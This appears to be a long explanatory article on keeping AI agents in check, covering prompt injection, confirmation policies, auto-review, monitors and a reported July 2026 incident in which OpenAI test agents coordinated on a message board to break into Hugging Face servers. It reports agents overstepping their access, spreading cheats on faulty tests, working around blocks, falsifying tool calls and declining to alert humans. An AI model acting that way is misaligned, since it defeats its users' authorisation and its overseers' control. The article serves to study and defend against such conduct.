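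The bound also applies only to attackers like the one in the test. Human testers, who posed as colleagues, online shops and other agents, found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. Changing the confirmation policy fixed the problems in the scenarios OpenAI retested. OpenAI acknowledged that some vulnerabilities remained when it launched dots. It judged them acceptable because the attacks were often hard to repeat and usually needed a lot of preparation, along with either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several services.

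### Can training solve it?

The case for training is that it has improved quickly and leaves the product's features intact. Less than two months passed between the general release of GPT-5.6 and the launch of Astra. Better attackers produce better training data for defenders, and OpenAI expects this cycle to continue. It also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist deception better than a person would, but says using such a model won't always be practical or affordable.

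The opposing view is that the weakness is part of what makes these models useful. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes experts who call the risks "a feature not a bug". A model that can follow instructions written in ordinary language can also follow the wrong ones, and training only changes how often it does. OpenAI conceded much of this in December 2025, when it said that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and that firm guarantees were difficult to make.

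System design can provide firmer guarantees than model training, but only for the attack routes its engineers have considered. The code environment and pop-up window failures were both flaws in ordinary software, and a better-trained model might not have prevented either. Such flaws are easier to fix permanently. Once OpenAI closed the pop-up route, that attack stopped working against everyone, whereas a model that has learned to resist one email may still follow the instructions in a reworded version.

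The evidence favours using training to make successful attacks rare, and system design to prevent them where even a rare success would be unacceptable. At Astra's measured failure rate, each email that tried to divert the firm's $3,680 payment to a false bank account would cost the firm about $8 on average. The firm could absorb that loss, but paying only into accounts already on file would block the attack at almost no cost. A single leak of every customer's contract might ruin the firm, so the agent that reads suppliers' emails should not have access to those contracts.

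## Permissions, confirmations and automatic review

An agent can also misuse its access without being attacked. OpenAI found examples when it simulated GPT-6 Astra's responses to its own employees' past requests. In one, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour, fix failing tests in the company's code and merge the fixes once they met certain conditions. Astra set up the helper but also let it use every available action in the connected chat, source-control and task systems, and turned off approval of individual actions. In another, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra looked through a running service's settings, found a secret token and used it to read Slack messages as the service.

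Both actions helped with the task and were possible with Astra's access, but neither user had authorised them. OpenAI says most such behaviour in coding work happens because the model is eager to finish the task and treats an action as allowed unless the user has clearly forbidden it.

The seal order could go wrong in the same way. At 15 a day, 400 seals last almost 27 days, so after ordering from Alder the assistant might also set up a monthly standing order. The purchasing connector would accept it, and it might be a good idea, but the employee asked for only one order.

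### Spelling out the limits

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) calls an action overeager if the user has not authorised it, even implicitly, and it changes something or reads sensitive data. In one test, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old-looking backup. The backup is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding agents deleted the backup.

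Users rarely list everything an agent may not do, so the agent has to infer the limits. To measure how much this matters, the researchers ran the same tasks with and without a passage stating what the user had consented to. Anthropic's Claude Code overreached on 17.1% of the paired tasks without the passage and on none with it. Across the full benchmark of 500 tasks, removing the passage raised the rate of overreach by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model tested.

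The software around the model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which agent it ran in. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, had the lowest rates, below those of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. *SNARE* (2026), which adapted its tasks to provoke overreach, found it in about one in five runs. Both studies chose tasks likely to make an agent overreach, so their rates don't represent everyday work.

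The UK AI Security Institute found that explicit limits also reduced malicious actions by GPT-6 Astra. The institute simulated difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, such as creating false identities to get harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

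In a sample of runs that were likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning always addressed what was in scope, but Astra often went ahead anyway. Its reasoning also often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced its actions.

The employee at the pump firm can therefore reduce the risk by writing "Place one order for 400 seals and do not set up any future orders." But nobody can foresee every unwanted action, so the firm needs other safeguards.

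### Five barriers around one order

The first safeguard is the *sandbox*, which the computer's operating system enforces whatever the model outputs. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can normally edit files and run commands in its working folder, but it must ask before editing files elsewhere or using the network. The sandbox would stop a program written by the assistant from contacting Alder's website, but not the standing order, which goes through the purchasing connector and uses that connector's own access token. It would not have protected the backup either, because an agent may delete files inside its working folder.

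*Access settings* determine when ChatGPT can use a connected app without asking. OpenAI treats purchases as a possible higher-risk action, so the settings would affect the seal order roughly as follows:

| Setting | Reading the offers | Placing the order |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks | ChatGPT asks |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | ChatGPT asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Normally goes ahead | ChatGPT asks or refuses |
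| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

The confirmation policy is only text in the model's context, so the model has to identify which actions the policy covers, such as purchases. The model would probably show the employee the draft order and wait for approval, but if it treated the standing order as part of the same purchase, it might not request a second approval.

The harness handles *approval of a single tool call*, so the model can't skip this step unless it can change the settings, as Astra did for the hourly helper. The employee sees a card with the app and the proposed action, and can deny it or allow it once. Some personal accounts also have a button that permanently allows similar actions, but OpenAI doesn't offer this to members of a company workspace. The standing order would produce a second card, which the employee could reject. In Codex, a tool call always needs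 approval if the tool's developer has labelled it destructive.

Auto-review can replace the person at this last step. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and results, and the exact action that needs approval, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions that the policy permits. A high-risk action also needs enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer denies any critical-risk action. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run.

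The reviewer should approve the order for 400 seals, which matches the employee's request, and deny the standing order, which nothing in the conversation supports. The assistant would then receive the reason for the denial and be told to find a safer alternative or ask the employee, and not to pursue the same result another way. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a denial for one retry, but the reviewer checks that retry too and can deny it again.

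### How often the models overstep

OpenAI tested the confirmation policy in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging, project management and sales. It made the tasks difficult on purpose, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each one had a safe way to finish. The share of tasks with a misaligned outcome was:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
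|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The overall rate can be lower than the rate for transactions, presumably because not every task involved one.

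The policy prevented more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's misaligned outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's. It helped Sol most with purchases, where the rule is simply to ask before buying. Data leaks are harder to cover because the model must first identify which recipients should not have the information. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks of each type it used, so the slight increase in Astra's data leaks with the policy may be due to chance. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, which suggests that training mattered more than the written instructions. But Astra still made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of these difficult cases with the policy in place, so firms still have good reason to require approval through the harness.

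Two other tests start just after something has blocked the model. In one, the barrier is an error such as "access denied". At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the other, auto-review has denied an action. Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. Astra may have respected every denial but not every error because the denial message includes an explicit instruction not to work around it, whereas a model can mistake an access error for a technical fault. OpenAI created both tests after Astra's training and ran them without its usual safeguards. Most of the access errors involved little risk of harm.

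To study more ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each write a new one, while another model simulated the tool results. A monitor then rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol received 73 flags at level 3, or one per 743 tasks, and Astra received 34, or one per 1,595. Neither model received a level 4 flag. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour and the flags were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

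Less serious flags were much more common, at 19.5% of tasks for Sol and 13.6% for Astra. These were often for a model overstating its confidence or success. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, which was the first step in the Slack token case.

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real work. Astra's reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model wrote down a suspicion, though the models may have had suspicions they didn't write down. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge model tried to pick the original record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The flags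 also depend on a monitor that reads the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's.

Dots also have to track changes in what they are allowed to do, because permission for one task may not extend to the next. OpenAI tested this by giving dots a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same workspace. Permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot had to work out the changes from business records, earlier decisions and its confirmation policy. OpenAI flagged scope violations in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. The violations were of moderate severity, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. OpenAI found no severe leaks or damage.

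If every task had the same independent risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would have raised the rate to 1 − (1 − 0.086)^(12/7), or about 14%. The actual rate was higher, which suggests that each task becomes riskier as the history grows. But OpenAI does not give the number of runs, so part of the difference could be chance. Setting an explicit reasoning budget improved the results for the longer sequence.

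Dots did better when someone told them about a change. In another test, the scope or permissions changed partway through a task, and dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 runs, including all 17 in which the permission change was explicit. With only 17 such runs, the true failure rate for explicit changes could still be as high as about 16%.

### What auto-review catches

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how auto-review works inside OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

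Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work, so the researchers created artificial ones to test how many the reviewer would miss. The reviewer, then GPT-5.4 Thinking at low effort, denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, including unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of actions in three categories of prompt injection. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering to the prompt injection set, the denial rate for that set fell to 90.2%, though they often agreed with the reviewer's assessment that the cases it allowed were not serious.

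OpenAI later tested auto-review on dots. It had GPT-6 Astra edit records of employees' dots so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by removing the user's approval. The reviewer did slightly worse when the user's authorisation was ambiguous. Each of the six types of risk had only 30 cases, so a single case changes a score by 3.3 percentage points.

Anthropic's reviewer had the same weakness with real cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, most of which Anthropic collected from its employees' sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. At the pump firm, the standing order would be harder to judge if the employee had earlier written "We mustn't run out of seals again."

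The two companies give their reviewers different information. OpenAI's reviewer can read tool results, so it can compare the order with Alder's offer of $9.20 a seal. Anthropic's reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It can't check where a price came from, but it also doesn't see hostile emails or the agent's arguments, so neither can persuade it to approve something. Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made its reviewer worse at catching overeager actions.

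Anthropic, which sells a competing product, commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with auto-review. Auto-review therefore prevented about 69% of the attacks that succeeded with full access, well below the 99.3% in OpenAI's test. One possible reason is that OpenAI counted only actions that reached the reviewer, whereas an attack can also succeed through an action that needs no approval. Trajectory Labs' test left out OpenAI's own browser safeguards, and OpenAI has since updated auto-review.

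Auto-review also can't catch overreach that stays within the sandbox, such as deleting the backup, because no request reaches the reviewer.

### Why people stop reading

The best argument for auto-review is that people review poorly when they have to approve many actions. In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

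Requiring approval from both the reviewer and a person would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% with the reviewer alone, because people caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through. However, the testers had no projects of their own at risk, and someone protecting a real customer database might read more carefully. Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant confirmations, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

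Evidence from real use also suggests that many people approve requests without reading them. Claude Code users accept 97% of permission requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" to dismiss requests, and that only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files.

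Frequent approval requests also lead people to weaken the barriers. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had permanently allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets an agent run almost any program outside the sandbox. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals.

Some of these users have a reasonable complaint. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user describes having to approve every routine update to a Notion project list. The user suggests allowing updates to selected pages while still requiring approval for destructive changes. A narrow rule like this would save time at little risk.

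But a system should not create such rules just because someone keeps clicking "allow". *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study with 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, recommends that systems not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. It also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or using automated review. Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

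Another way to reduce interruptions is to make the model ask less often. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and its guide offers prompts for dealing with "unnecessary approval pauses". Developers can use one to tell the model to "bias towards action" unless a step is clearly destructive or irreversible, and another to tell it that it needs no permission for anything "strongly implied from the task instruction". This is risky advice for an agent that can spend money, because both models and reviewers make more mistakes when they must infer what the user has authorised. For example, the assistant could treat an order for 400 seals as permission to keep buying them so that the user never runs out.

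The same guide makes the better suggestion of finishing all the authorised work first and then asking the user to approve a concrete result. People seem to give such decisions more thought. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests, though this may be partly because plans more often need changes.

For the seal order, the assistant should read the offers and check the stock without asking. It should then show the employee a single request with the supplier, part number, quantity, price and delivery date. Auto-review can compare the final tool call with what the employee approved. The purchasing system can also reject all standing orders from the assistant, which would stop this one even if the model, the employee and auto-review all missed it.

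## When agents influence one another

Permissions and reviewers mostly deal with one agent working for one user. But agents also read each other's messages, copy each other's methods and take on work from each other, so a group can do things its members would rarely do alone.

Part of the reason is the size of the group. If each of 10,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of breaking a certain rule, about ten will break it. The rule-breaking will probably stop with those ten if the other agents can't see what happened, but if they can, many more may break the rule too.

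Imagine that the pump firm has 50 agents checking suppliers' invoices, with a shared log of how they cleared each one. The agents must compare every invoice with the original offer, but the software accepts any invoice whose price matches the "offer price" field. One agent can't find an offer, so it copies the price from the invoice into the field, and the software marks the invoice as accepted. The other agents can now see in the log a method that works and an apparent sign that the firm allows it.

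### How an accepted cheat spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this effect in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment before running it. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to suit a particular test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

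Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's submitted code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Both groups had the same rule against cheating.

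Seeing more accepted cheats had a further effect, though most of the change came from the first one:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Copying is therefore not inevitable, but it isn't clear that Anthropic's models are generally less prone to it, since in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

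The experiments suggest that an accepted cheat influences other agents both by appearing to give permission and by showing them how to pass. When Vaid noted in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The code was the same, so the note must have made the difference. But 68% is still high for a method recorded as penalized. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. The pump firm might therefore do better to remove rejected shortcuts from its log, although Vaid has not tested this.

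Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed that it had.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours but not whether the system had accepted it. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network at the start. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker causal evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid controlled only where the first cheater was, and cheating neighbours also became more common in later rounds. Stronger evidence comes from the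 networks where honest agents posted warnings, in which only 12% of agents cheated after three rounds.

None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Within a single conversation, however, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new context for each task may therefore be an easy way to limit the spread of cheating.

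All of these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about four fifths of the agents ran on Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The exact percentages probably don't apply to invoices or seal orders. But a few months earlier, a much larger group of agents had behaved similarly, with real consequences.

### The Hugging Face incident

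In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models find and use security flaws. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

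Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to reach the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found that it could leave messages in an internal service that many agents shared, and it asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research,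 which both study risks from AI. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents soon divided up the work. The agent that had started the board gave its notes to another, which had the same task and a larger budget. While it was active, this successor sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results. When one of them hesitated, another pressed it to keep its commitment, saying the information would save "hundreds" of others.

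Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. They continued because they had read about ExploitGym online and expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the flags. Some hoped to learn more about the scoring system on Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds left other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part in all. They ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some private data.

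None of this could have improved their scores. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found its flag, so the flags they already had would have passed.

### Why so many agents joined

Wijk and colleagues used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scoring system, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 as acting on an assignment from another agent and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Learning about the scoring system was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or earlier attempts was the main motive for about 30%.

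OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. The difference matters for prevention. Better protection of the answers would discourage agents that are looking for them, but not agents that already have them and are trying to satisfy a check that doesn't exist. For those agents, removing impossible tasks or providing an acceptable way to stop would be more useful. The two accounts overlap, however, since OpenAI also describes the agents' mistaken idea of the scoring system. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to separate, and that they didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

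Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, on the grounds that the task was impossible and that it had "peers doing it". As in Vaid's experiments, it treated other agents' behaviour as a reason to break a rule. In an example from OpenAI, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, although only Hugging Face could have given permission.

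Agents sometimes restrained each other too. One considered emailing the owner of a private data set through an account it had broken into, and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the plan because it would deceive a real person, and the first agent obeyed. But ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did, and the veto system was easy to abuse. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied.

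The investigators found only three to six cases where an agent considered telling a person what was happening, and none where it tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that there was nobody to tell. Others raised concerns on the message board, even though the agents there were carrying out the attack.

### How OpenAI found out

The attack slowed on 12 July, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at about the same time for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced a security incident three days later. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the incident had affected its data.

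On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to agents that had gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

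OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. According to its technical report, agents began leaving each other notes during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the board or how important it was.

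### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the independent one is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 records of agents' work, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, but they eventually received about 1,300, including the agents' reasoning. To check how complete this collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to an agent in it, so their picture of what happened on the board is fairly reliable.

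The investigators' conclusions about motives are less certain. There was too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on Sol had joined the attack. Sol made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's harmless-sounding description of malicious code was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying but say they might not have noticed if it had. They also found tool calls that agents had falsified in about 7% of the records, though all the cases they found were small tests.

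The terms of access also limited the independence of the report. OpenAI set the period under investigation, could remove any non-public information, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators could not run the research model that had driven the attack. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions.

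The investigation's limited scope is a bigger problem than the redactions. METR had earlier proposed that such an investigation should examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. This investigation did not cover any of those questions or assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. There is good reason to look for a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a report, based on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

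OpenAI believes that models trained to work together through an official tool learned to look for other ways to communicate when that tool was unavailable. It also found that some cheating during training had earned rewards, which made the models more likely to cheat again. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check it against the training data.

### The lawsuit and OpenAI's changes

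California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In its August report, OpenAI had described the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. But it also acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The warning on 27 June in particular suggests that such an incident could have been expected, because staff had already linked the message board to the same benchmark. The exact attack on Hugging Face was much harder to predict.

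After the incident, OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also paused some training of its leading models, including Astra, for two weeks. The company placed high-risk work in more isolated environments, with several independent barriers to the internet, and introduced alignment tests that a model like Astra must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it. It is also training models to resist manipulation by other agents, setting clearer rules for who can stop an experiment, and planning much wider monitoring.

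OpenAI's products already had protections that the tested agents lacked. In preliminary experiments, the products' instructions and harness reduced attacks on off-limits infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks more than 100-fold. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. These results suggest that ordinary users faced much less risk than the incident alone implies. They also show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on protections that researchers may turn off for a test.

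### Zero failures in the follow-up tests

OpenAI then tested whether GPT-6 Astra would repeat the behaviour. In one test, other agents posted improper instructions on a message board. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did, according to figures quoted in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In another test, the model received a difficult or impossible task and could attack planted, off-limits targets. OpenAI's launch post reports that, without the safeguards used in its products, Sol went beyond the permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

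These are large improvements, but the second test closely resembles the incident that OpenAI had just spent weeks studying. According to the LessWrong post, the biggest improvements came in tests related to the incident, while results on more realistic tests improved less. It also expresses doubt that OpenAI could have corrected such serious problems so quickly, and suggests that Astra may recognise tests without saying so in its reasoning. OpenAI's own results give some support to the first point, since the most serious flags in its simulation of everyday coding work fell by about half, not to zero. The suggestion about Astra is harder to confirm or rule out.

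Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI expanded its explanation of how the planted-target test relates to Astra's training and to the incident. It also added a warning that passing these tests does not prove the model is reliable in other settings. Astra's malicious actions in the UK AI Security Institute's exercises support that warning. Even a very low failure rate could matter in a large group of agents, since a single agent started the message board in July.

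### Planned and unplanned contact

OpenAI's subagents depend on communication between agents, which the company does not consider a problem in itself. In planned delegation, a root agent divides up one user's task, and the agents communicate through an OpenAI channel that identifies each sender. On the July message board, agents with unrelated tasks used an unapproved channel, under names that any agent could use. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature could help show which agent had written "GO", but not that the agent had any right to give permission.

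An agent can pass on only the permissions it has. The employee at the pump firm asked for a comparison of two offers, so the root agent can tell `birch_offer` to read Birch's offer. It can't authorise the subagent to enter Birch's sales system with a password found online, because the employee couldn't authorise that either. If an unrelated agent leaves the same instruction in a shared file, the subagent should treat it like an instruction in a supplier's email, since the file may contain useful information but gives the subagent no new permissions.

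Planned contact between agents can still spread bad habits, since Vaid's teams used a record that was part of their official setup. The pump firm should therefore have its software look up the price in the original offer before marking an invoice as accepted, instead of relying on what an agent enters. It should also let agents send an invoice to a person when they can't find the offer, so that they have an honest way to report a check they can't complete. This might not be enough on its own, because many of Vaid's agents cheated even though they were allowed to stop.

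## Monitoring the whole system

The pump firm can give its invoice agents a way to report a check they can't complete, but some of them may still copy the price without reporting the problem. A monitor is meant to catch this. Auto-review holds each action that needs approval until it has approved or rejected it. OpenAI's monitor follows the whole task, including the steps that need no approval, but it runs alongside the agent without making it wait.

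### What a monitor reads and what it can stop

A *reasoning-only* monitor reads the agent's inputs and its chain of thought (the text a model writes before it acts or answers). An *action-only* monitor reads the inputs, tool calls, tool results and final answer. A *full-context* monitor reads all of these, and OpenAI uses this kind for GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose an invoice agent enters $9.20 as the offer price and the software accepts the invoice. From the actions alone, this could be a correct entry, an honest mistake or a cheat. If the agent's reasoning includes "I can't find the offer, but the invoice price will pass", a monitor can identify the cheat. Deleting the firm's purchasing records would look alarming even without the reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in cases like the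 invoice entry, where the reasoning is the main clue.

OpenAI's monitor sorts misaligned behaviour into 11 categories and rates its severity, as it did in the replay of employees' coding tasks. Level 4, the highest, is for behaviour that seems part of a broader misaligned plan, and so far only false alarms and artificial test cases have triggered it. Inside the company, the system also gives each problem a priority. It pages the security team about P0 problems, the top priority, and alerts staff less urgently about the rest.

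As an automatic first response to a potentially serious problem, the monitor can pause or end a customer's conversation. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users to compare the monitor's findings with what they wanted, and to leave the task stopped if they can't decide whether it is safe. Some users can let the agent continue, with the monitor still running. In other cases, such as on mobile, OpenAI can't give a detailed explanation and the user can't resume the chat.

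For developers, the protection depends on how their software sends requests, as OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains:

| Type of request | Does OpenAI monitor it? | Can the monitor stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API with saved reasoning, WebSocket or OpenAI's own summaries of long contexts | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes, and it can send alerts | No |
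| Chat Completions, another OpenAI interface | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

In the middle row, each request arrives without an identifier linking it to earlier ones, so the monitor can examine individual requests but can't reconstruct the whole task from them.

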